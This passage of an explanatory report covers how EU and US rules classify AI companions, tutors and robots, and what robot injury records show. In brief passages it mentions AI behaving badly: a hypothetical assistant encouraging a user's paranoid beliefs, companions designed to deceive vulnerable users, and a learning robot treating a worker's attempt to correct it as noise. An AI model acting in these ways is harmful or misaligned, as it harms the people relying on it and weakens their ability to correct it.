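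The same objection applies to the "limited operational rights" that the proposal gives to companions in the middle tier, such as protection against arbitrary deactivation. Ning and Ding justify these rights as protection for users who are attached to their companions. A duty on the company to give notice and keep the service running for a reasonable period would protect the same users and be easier to set aside if the companion turned out to be dangerous.

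Bryson would go further and keep machines out of such roles. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that because people own robots and determine their goals, companies should build and sell them as servants, not as companions or peers. In her view, treating robots as persons misplaces responsibility and diverts human care to objects that cannot benefit from it. A group convened by British research councils in 2010 drew up similar principles. Under these, robots are manufactured artefacts, their machine nature should be transparent, and nobody should design them to deceive vulnerable users.

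This view usefully keeps attention on the company. New York's law for minors partly applies it by banning companions from claiming to have feelings or a real relationship. The drawback is that some isolated or socially anxious people may benefit from a machine that does more than act as a tool. Earp and colleagues suggest that some could use such a machine to practise for relationships with other people.

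People may become attached to a system even when it is presented as a tool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that matched patterns in what people typed and turned their words back into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The maker of the girl's tutor can stop it from calling itself her friend, but must still decide what it should do if she writes at midnight that she can't go on.

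## Which features decide a system's duties under EU law?

American states have written separate laws for AI systems that act as companions, nurses or therapists. The European Union covers nearly all AI systems, with or without bodies, with a single statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act assigns duties by risk tier. Embodiment, autonomy and social role all help to decide a system's tier, though autonomy matters least.

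Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything but medical or safety reasons. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, whose makers and users carry most of the Act's duties. Article 50 requires disclosure, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves other systems almost entirely to voluntary codes. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) counts these as four tiers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three because it does not treat disclosure as a separate level of risk. The provider of a chatbot that interviews job applicants, for instance, has both the high-risk duties and the duty to disclose.

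| Rule | What brings a system under it | Result | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | A banned practice, such as exploiting someone's age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm | Ban on sale and use | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for sexual images of real people without consent and child abuse material |
| Article 6(2) and Annex III | A sensitive use on the list | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
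| Article 6(1) and Annex I | A link to the safety of a regulated product | High-risk duties, directly or through the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50 | Conversation with people, synthetic content or emotion recognition | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |

### Regulated products and sensitive uses

Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product's law requires an outside body to check the product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment). Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check by following official standards, but the AI system is still high-risk.

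Having a body is therefore not enough to make an AI system high-risk. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission expects most AI in washing machines, thermostats and televisions to stay out of the high-risk group, because a fault would usually cause discomfort rather than injury. A body isn't necessary either, since software alone can be a medical device.

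Annex III classifies systems by role across eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It names specific uses in each area, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams. Most of these uses put the system in a position of authority over people, like an examiner, a loan officer or a border guard. The only caring role listed is sorting emergency patients, and no entry covers a companion or a friend. The drafters seem to have worried most about systems that can refuse people something.

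### What is left for autonomy to do

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, so a program with no autonomy is outside the Act. More autonomy does not by itself move a system up a tier. If a company sold the bill-paying agent from the earlier example in the EU, it would be in the same tier whether the user approved every payment or only read about it in a log, because paying household bills is not on the list in Annex III.

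Human supervision can move a system to a lower risk tier, though. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it only prepares a file for a human decision or checks work that a person has already finished. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify, but they must document the decision and register the system. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers adjust how they measure risk until the system falls into a lower tier.

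Dividing a job among several agents should not help a provider avoid the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Once a system is high-risk, its autonomy matters again, because Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so two high-risk exam-marking systems could need quite different oversight.

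### What providers and deployers must do

Articles 16 and 26 contain the main lists of duties, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce. Other articles add details.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale or use | Assess and reduce risks; check the training data; write technical documentation and instructions; build in logs and human oversight; test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; complete the conformity assessment and attach the CE mark; register where necessary | Appoint competent people to oversee the system; tell workers before using it at work; in some public and financial uses, assess its effects on fundamental rights |
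| During use | Run a quality management system; monitor how the system performs after sale; keep the logs under its control | Follow the instructions; make sure the input data suit the purpose; monitor the system; keep logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct, withdraw or recall the system; report serious incidents | Suspend use if there is a serious risk; inform the provider and the authorities |

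The AI Act exempts people who use AI privately from the deployer's duties (exemption reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A parent who installs a high-risk AI tutor at home is therefore not a deployer, although a school that uses the same tutor to assess its pupils is.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July, postponed them by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. A system already on the market when the duties begin need not meet them until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same model are exempt too. A company that launched a high-risk AI tutor in November 2027 could keep selling it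 unchanged to private schools, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter more for machines whose software isn't updated than for chatbots.

### What counts as a safety component

A component can qualify by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. Under the purpose test, the provider must intend it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Commission gives the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. Under the failure test, the provider's intention doesn't matter. AI that controls the timing of lift doors qualifies because the doors could crush someone if it fails, even if its only purpose is to move passengers efficiently. Software that makes a gas boiler more efficient also qualifies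 if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating does not.

The July regulation excludes from this definition systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control. But the next paragraph of the regulation includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the lift-door software remains a safety component even if a firm calls it a productivity feature. EU institutions presented the regulation as a narrowing of the definition. The European Parliament's summary, for example, emphasises that products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties.

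An outside assessment no longer counts towards high-risk status if a product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This narrows the high-risk group more clearly and should keep some harmless wireless devices out of it.

The failure test may also reach some psychological harm. The European Commission's draft guidelines count trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. On that reading, a chatbot in a teddy bear could be a safety component, because toys are regulated products. The same chatbot as an app on a child's phone would probably not be high-risk. Phones are also regulated, as radio equipment, but an app that a family installs later is hardly a component of the phone, and manufacturers may assess a phone's safety without an outside body. The guidelines are not binding, and the draft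 predates the July changes.

### Moving machinery out of the main regime

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply, and legislators put the AI requirements into the product's own law. In July, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

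The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, takes effect on 20 January 2027. Unlike the AI Act's tiers, it attaches specific duties to autonomy. It refers to machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy and have "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through learning. Their manufacturers must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour develops. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

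The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress that operators face and to take account of stress from interaction when people and machines share a space. This partly addresses the problem of a robot that moves at a permitted speed but frightens someone by coming up from behind. However, the regulation sets no threshold for stress, so engineers have no numerical limit to design to, comparable to the force limits in newtons.

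Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, argue that the regulation still leaves large gaps for collaborative robots that learn, and that existing rules neglect workers' mental health. They describe failures that a force limit would not prevent, such as a robot treating a worker's attempt to correct it as noise. They propose a new EU regulation under which robots would enforce workplace safety rules on themselves and on the people beside them. This could help when a robot detects a danger before a worker does, but, as the paper acknowledges, it would raise new questions about who is responsible for a bad decision.

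An EU announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the July move ends overlapping requirements while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should not have to assess an AI component under one law and then the whole machine, including that component, under another. The Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties for Annex I products begin on the same date, so the move leaves no gap in protection if the Commission meets the deadline.

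EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups and Amnesty International, calls the wider package "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". For machinery, the text of the European Union's regulation partly supports this criticism. It requires the Commission to carry over the technical requirements and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A factory would therefore lose its specific AI Act duty to tell workers about a high-risk system that controls a machine, although general EU workplace law requires employers to consult workers about new technology.

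The list also omits Article 25, which requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. Without that rule, a robot manufacturer would have to negotiate for the information and access, though the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on those models.

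The duplication argument looks stronger for the danger of being hit or crushed, because the Machinery Regulation already covers that danger and will gain AI requirements. The critics' argument is stronger for employers' duties and for harms that a machinery inspector doesn't usually look for. EUROGIP itself cautions that the result depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. The Parliament or the Council could block those rules by objecting within two months, which might delay them past the deadline.

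### Classifying the confidant, the arm and the humanoid

The three deployments from the opening example use the same model, but EU law classifies them differently. For each one, the provider has to check whether it is an AI system, whether Article 5 bans it, whether Annex I or Annex III makes it high-risk, and whether Article 50 applies.

The confidant is a text assistant, which counts as an AI system. Article 5 would ban it if it exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, distorted the user's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness does not clearly fit that list, and ordinary encouragement to keep chatting would probably fall short of significant harm. A general text assistant is not a product covered by Annex I, and Annex III does not list companionship as a use. That leaves Article 50, which requires the provider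 to make sure the man knows he is talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, though he already knows.

Small changes to the product could change this result. If the company advertised the assistant as a treatment for depression, it could become a medical device, and it would be high-risk if its device class required outside assessment. If the company added a voice mode intended to infer sadness from how the man speaks, the assistant could become high-risk as an emotion recognition system, because the Act defines these systems by their use of biometric data. Inferring sadness from his typed words would not meet that definition. Either change could make the assistant high-risk even if the man depended on it no more than before.

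The car-parts maker's model plans the factory arm's movements, so Annex I is the likely route. The model's purpose is production, so it doesn't meet the purpose test. It probably doesn't meet the failure test either if a fence and an independent stopping system keep people safe whatever the model plans. Without those safeguards, a bad plan could injure a worker, and the model would be a safety component under the AI Act.

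An AI system used with an industrial arm would still need to meet the condition on outside assessment to count as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation's list of products subject to stricter assessment includes learning systems only if they perform safety functions, and it does not include industrial arms in general. A learned vision system that stops the arm when someone approaches would therefore usually be high-risk, while a model that only plans production usually would not. The list refers to self-evolving behaviour, so there is some doubt about whether it covers vision models that stop learning before they leave the factory.

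So the system that prevents the injury gets stricter scrutiny than the one that chooses the dangerous movement. This is sensible as long as the protective system works independently of the planning model, because the factory can then tolerate mistakes in the plan. If the factory relies on the planning model to avoid people, the model performs a safety function and its classification should change. Article 50 adds little here. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes that it does not cover assembly robots that interact only with each other in a closed industrial setting.

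The home-care humanoid's classification depends first on what its maker says it is for. A general household helper would probably be machinery, while a lifting aid for disabled patients could be a medical device, which would keep it in Section A. Suppose the robot is machinery and a learned controller keeps it upright while it lifts the woman. If the controller failed, the robot could drop her, and the controller also performs a safety function by preventing falls. It would probably need outside assessment and so be high-risk, with most of its duties coming from the Machinery Regulation.

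After the section change, only a few articles still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 is not among them. Read literally, the law would then, oddly, require the maker to tell the woman that she is talking to an AI if the humanoid were low-risk, but not if it were high-risk. A regulator could avoid this by treating the conversational software as a separate AI system, to which Article 50 would still apply. None of these steps depends on the humanoid's role as her main company.

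### Where intended purpose and occupied role part

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. This definition covers the assigned role and much of the claimed role. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote them. An assistant that its provider presents as useful for almost everything, without consistent limits, would also count as intended for high-risk uses.

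Under that reading, the lonely man's assistant could be high-risk after all, for a reason unrelated to how he uses it. If its maker advertises it for any task and an employer could foreseeably use it to rank job applicants, its intended purpose includes recruitment. The maker could avoid the high-risk classification by clearly ruling out recruitment everywhere, without changing anything for the man who confides in the assistant every night.

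The girl's maths tutor has the same problem. If its provider sells it to schools to assess pupils and choose their next exercises, it probably falls under the education heading of Annex III because of its power over her schooling. Its risk tier does not change when she begins to tell it about her parents' separation, even though that use may put her at the most risk.

A deployer can change a system's intended purpose. If a school takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and sets it up to mark exams, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must give the school documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. But the girl is neither a provider nor a deployer, so she can't change the tutor's intended purpose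 by using it differently.

How people actually use a system matters more after it has been classified. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, possible effects on children and other vulnerable people, and what they learn from monitoring the system after sale. If the tutor were already high-risk because it assesses pupils, its provider would have reason to plan for personal conversations. The provider of a companion that is not high-risk has no such duty under the Act, even if all the companion's users are lonely.

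The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses, but only within the eight areas already listed. It could probably add another use in education. Companionship falls outside those areas, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it.

### How practitioners apply the rules

These distinctions are hard to apply without a lawyer. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the classification rules into an online questionnaire and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 classify their own AI projects, then had the other 67 use the tool alone.

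Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 mentioned the question about other EU product laws and outside assessment, which decides whether the Annex I route applies. In the observed group, only half of those who answered a later survey felt confident using the tool without help. The term "safety component" was especially difficult because its meaning varies between laws. The Machinery Regulation requires both that the component has a protective purpose and that its failure would be dangerous, while under the AI Act either is enough, so an experienced machinery engineer could confidently apply the wrong test.

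Several people also answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, when they should have considered its intended use. This often led them to the wrong classification. Imagining misuse is still a reasonable way to think about danger, and their answers suggest that the Act's focus on the provider's purpose doesn't come naturally to engineers.

The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it can't show what share of systems companies misclassify. All the participants worked for the same company, and the researchers finished collecting data before February 2025. The July 2026 definition may have made the purpose test easier to understand, but engineers must still know which product law applies and what assessment it requires.

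### Paying for harm after the event

The revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software as well as hardware, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. People can claim compensation for harm including death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as some damage to property and data.

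The lonely man could therefore have a claim that ordinary American negligence law would probably deny him. Suppose an update causes the assistant to encourage his paranoid beliefs, and a psychiatrist diagnoses him with a disorder that needs treatment. He could claim without a physical injury, but distress alone would not be enough, and he would have to show that a defect in the product caused his illness. His claim would also be uncertain because the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. The company could argue that the harm came from what the assistant told him, while he would argue that the software generating those replies was defective.

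The AI Act's tiers can affect such a case. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm suffered. The woman whom the humanoid drops could cite the Machinery Regulation's requirements for the humanoid's control system. The man could cite far fewer rules because his assistant is not high-risk. A court might still presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made it excessively difficult for him to prove, but he would have to show that it was likely.

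When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its presentation and its ability to keep learning after sale. The role a system plays in practice is therefore relevant, even if it was sold for a different one. If a company sells a general assistant but has records of thousands of people confiding in the assistant every night, the company will struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

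## What do records of robot injuries show?

Legislators decide in advance which machines need stricter rules, and injury records can be used to check those decisions. The best records for testing whether having a physical body predicts harm come from American workplaces, which have used industrial robots since the early 1960s. Researchers have used three sources to count robot injuries there.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched its short descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and checked the matches by hand. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78 percent), the robot struck or caught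 the person while moving under its own power. In at least 24 (59 percent), someone was maintaining the robot at the time.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied severe injuries using reports that employers must send to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, when a worker is hospitalized or loses a finger, limb or eye. They identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries.

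The largest collection of robot injury records also includes cuts and bruises. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) did a keyword search of claims to the state insurer that pays injured workers' medical bills and lost wages. They found 2,399 possible cases, and three reviewers confirmed that 1,076 involved a robot. In 85 percent of the confirmed cases, the worker missed at most a week of work.

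| Source | Years | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne: US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) | Descriptions that were brief or used other words, such as "manipulator" |
| Sanders and colleagues: severe US injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) | Minor injuries; states that run their own safety programmes; thin descriptions |
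| Suresh and colleagues: Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) | Most very large employers, which insure themselves; the self-employed; injuries nobody claimed for |

The number of deaths barely changed, staying between seven and nine in each period of five or six years. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, so the risk per robot probably fell. This is especially likely because descriptions became more detailed in later years, which made robot deaths easier to find.

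In Ohio, claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they could not calculate rates because they had no reliable count of employees. Claims would also fall if factories employed fewer people, and the last year in the data was the first year of the pandemic.

### The body predicts the kind of injury

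A robot's body is a good guide to the kind of injuries it will cause. Sanders and colleagues found that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. This makes sense, because a fixed arm usually works at the height of a person's hands and head, whereas a vehicle runs along the floor. In a typical case from 2021, a man was working on one automated vehicle when a second drove its forks into his leg (The Machine Record, *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*).

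Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system designed to detect a whole person may miss the part most at risk.

The same records provide much less evidence about which robots are more dangerous. Stationary robots caused 83 percent of the deaths, but they were also the most common kind. Each mobile robot was nearly twice as likely to kill someone as each stationary one if stationary robots made up 90 percent of those in use, but only about half as likely if they made up 70 percent. Nobody recorded the true share or how many hours people spent near each type.

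### Access and maintenance

When people got hurt depended largely on what they were doing. A fence protects workers while a robot is producing parts, but someone has to go inside the fence when the robot jams. Layne found details of the maintenance work for 17 of the deaths, and in 12 of these the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

If maintenance takes up 10 percent of the time people spend near robots, and 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, then an hour of maintenance was about thirteen times as deadly as any other hour near robots. The 10 percent is an assumption, but the death rates would be equal only if maintenance took up about 59 percent of that time.

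Two OSHA investigations show how workers come within reach of a robot. In a 2018 case, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the robots. The worker watched two complete cycles without trouble, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm came down and killed the worker (The Machine Record, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*). In 2019, a worker looking for a fault in a laser went inside a machine and closed its interlocked door, and a robotic arm struck the worker and ruptured the worker's intestines (The Machine Record, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). An interlock normally stops a machine while the door is open, so closing the door from inside can remove the protection.

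For traditional robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area, and fully shutting down and locking off the power before any non-routine work. These duties fall mostly on employers, but a manufacturer can make them easier to meet, for example by letting workers clean a sensor from outside the fence.

At least 202 robot-related injury claims in Ohio (19 percent) involved a robot without power. Falls, slips and trips made up 11 percent of all the claims but 30 percent of the costs. Limiting how hard a robot arm may hit someone would not protect a technician who falls while working on the arm.

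### How many of the Ohio robots were collaborative?

Suresh and colleagues report that 815 of the Ohio claims (75.7 percent) involved robot arms used for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. This looks alarming because engineers are supposed to make these applications safe enough for people to stand beside.

However, the reviewers had to classify each robot from a description of one to three sentences. They counted applications "such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection, and welding" as collaborative, though robots also do all of these behind fences. They could confirm that the robot was uncaged in only 336 of all 1,076 claims, so at least 479 of the "collaborative" claims involved a robot that was caged or whose surroundings were unknown. Many of the claims also predate ISO's 2016 contact limits.

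The figure is good evidence that most of the injured people were working closely with a robot arm, but we can infer little from it about whether modern force-limited arms are dangerous without a fence.

### How a driverless forklift killed a warehouse worker

In 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarises the state's investigation.

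The company's forklifts navigated the warehouse using lasers and reflectors. If a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it sounded an alarm and stopped. Once the obstacle was gone, it started again by itself. The manufacturer therefore required anyone removing an obstacle to press the emergency stop first.

The coordinator heard an alarm and went to the forklift. Investigators believe that a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and caught on the raised forks, and that he bent or knelt under them to pull it free without first pressing the emergency stop. The sensors could not detect him there. When the plastic came away, the forklift resumed its job and lowered the forks, crushing him against the vehicle.

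The forklift could kill him because it had a body, but its autonomy also mattered, since it restarted without anyone confirming that the area was clear. If it had waited for someone to press a button well away from the forks, he would probably have survived.

The investigators recommended that employers write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their procedures, train workers and carry out spot checks. These measures would help, but the general machine safety standard ranks measures of this kind last. A different restart procedure, or sensors that covered the space under the forks, would have protected even a worker who forgot to use the emergency stop, but those changes are mainly up to the manufacturer.

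Machines with almost no autonomy can cause similar accidents. Schoonover and colleagues also describe a worker operating a demolition robot with a remote control on his waist. As he moved the power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. As with the forklift, nobody had engaged the emergency stop.

### Injuries from the pace of work

Robots can also injure people without touching them. Amazon's warehouse robots replace much of the long-distance walking and heavy lifting that workers do in traditional warehouses, so the remaining human work is faster and more repetitive. Carrier Management (2020) reported that Amazon expected workers in traditional warehouses to handle about 100 items an hour and those in robotic ones up to 400.

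The first comparisons found higher injury rates at Amazon warehouses with robots. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), the news organisation Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 warehouses and found rates 50 percent higher at those with robots. A union coalition calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 percent above the other sites according to OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the time off it gives injured workers to recover inflated the numbers. These comparisons also can't separate the effect of robots from other differences between warehouses. Amazon might, for example, have put robots in its busiest ones.

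Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tried to deal with this problem with a "triple difference" design. A double difference compares the change in injuries at robotic warehouses with the change at traditional ones over the same period, which cancels out any constant difference between the two groups. A third comparison helps to rule out changes that affected one group for reasons other than robots. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

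Ravindran and colleagues found 40 percent fewer severe injuries at the robotic warehouses but 77 percent more non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that severe injuries, such as broken bones, were those that made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no time off. They increased most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which suggests the pace of work was part of the cause. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts, in which workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically exhausting but complained of higher targets and monotony.

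These results may partly explain the earlier figures. Suppose a traditional warehouse has five severe and five non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Applying the two percentages gives a robotic warehouse three severe injuries and almost nine non-severe ones, so the total rises from 10 to nearly 12. A study that combined both types would find the robotic warehouse about 18 percent more dangerous, even though fewer people had injuries bad enough to keep them at home.

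The study covers only one company, and robots were not randomly assigned to warehouses, so some other difference between the warehouses may still have affected the results. But the Ohio data also contain many injuries that didn't involve a blow from a robot. Overexertion and similar strains made up 21 percent of the claims, including injuries from lifting robot parts and repeatedly loading a machine.

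A robot's body contributes to these injuries because its speed makes the higher targets possible. However, the employer sets the targets and decides how often people change tasks. A robot maker could meet every contact limit and still have no control over either. If safety duties covered only harm that robots cause directly, nobody would have a specific duty to prevent the type of injury that most clearly increased in this study.

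Injury records also omit injuries that robots prevented. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that found that jobs became 4 percent less physically intense and disability fell 5 percent where workers had more exposure to robots. A rule that discouraged all robots because some injure people could therefore leave more workers doing physically demanding jobs.

### What 126 events reveal about humanoids

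The American workplace records contain little about humanoids, which hardly any workplaces used at the time. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) compiled 126 events in which something went wrong between a humanoid and a person. The events come from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Wen and a paid annotator labelled each event separately and agreed closely on the warning signs.

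| Type of event | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a person | 18 | 14.3% |
| Arm or torso strikes a person | 15 | 11.9% |
| Robot moves wrongly after misperceiving something | 13 | 10.3% |
| Robot crushes or pinches someone during a handover | 12 | 9.5% |
| Robot drops an object or tool | 11 | 8.7% |
| Leg swings into a person | 10 | 7.9% |
| Six other types, including startling someone | 47 | 37.3% |

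Falls and swinging legs are hazards that a fixed arm doesn't have, so the collection again supports the view that a robot's body predicts the kind of harm. It also gives some support to ISO's decision to write a separate standard for robots that must balance. In about 73 percent of the events, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within about a second, so a person nearby would have little time to react.

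The percentages describe what researchers published and what people filmed and put online, so they are not injury statistics. Wen chose videos from sources such as manufacturers, laboratories and conferences, and manufacturers have little reason to post their worst accidents. The events also come from industrial tasks, so they are weak evidence about a humanoid that helps someone out of bed.

Wen uses the warning signs in a formula that estimates the probability of an accident. In a simulated fall, a slipping foot alone gives a probability of 0.12, a twist of the torso raises this to 0.46, and a sideways shift in balance raises it to 0.81. Wen makes clear that these numbers illustrate the method and are not measured frequencies. To find out how often a slip leads to a fall, researchers would also need to count the slips from which the robot recovered, but the collection contains only events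 that ended in a hazard.

### Humanoids in front of crowds

Several incidents since late 2025 happened outside factories. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports about AI incidents. Its entries can help locate cases, but they are not the results of an investigation.

The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked an engineer, causing him pain, during a test in which it copied human movements. The entry presents the incident as a malfunction, but if the robot was faithfully copying a kick, it may have been working properly, and the mistake may have been to stand within its reach.

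The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that malfunctioned at a public demonstration in Chengdu and injured an elderly spectator. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes several humanoids that lost control in August 2026 during preparations for two events in Beijing. Some crashed into barriers and one broke at the waist, but the report mentions only property damage.

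*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes an accident at an amusement park in Xinjiang. A humanoid robot was performing martial arts when a kindergarten boy leaned in close, and its foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. Local media identified the robot as a G1. Lim adds that another G1 had injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi.

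Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was working "as intended". If they are right, the robot carried out its programmed kick correctly, and the failure was that nothing kept the child away from it. As in the factory cases, access to the machine mattered as much as the machine itself. The organiser could have put up a barrier, and the manufacturer could have made the robot stop when someone came close.

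Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons. That figure, if accurate, is well below the industrial limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact on the chest. But that limit is meant for adult workers, so a company could not use it to show that a performance is safe for children.

### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots are smaller than most industrial machines, but they work among people who never agreed to be near them. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone among the harms from robots run by Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics. The entry is unreliable, though, because its automated explanation refers to humanoid robots and to an article without any realised harm, which doesn't match the summary. Anyone counting injuries would need to check the original reports and find out whether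 the robot hit the cyclist or the reverse.

Other incidents damaged only property. In Chicago, robots from the same two companies shattered the glass of two bus shelters in separate collisions, according to the OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026). In Miami, a hardware failure stopped a Coco robot on a railway track, and a train destroyed it. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) notes that human "safety pilots" monitor these robots. Their supervision was not enough here, since a person watching remotely cannot lift a broken robot off a track.

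An earlier case shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot reportedly reversed into an Arizona State University employee and injured her (AI Incident Database, *Incident 813*). Starship told the news site 404 Media that the robot had touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed "after detecting an oncoming vehicle". But according to a police report quoted in the database, no vehicle was trying to enter a garage when the robot changed direction and struck her. The accounts differ on why the robot made contact with her, which a court would need to know to decide whether Starship had been careless.

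### Codes, hours and near misses

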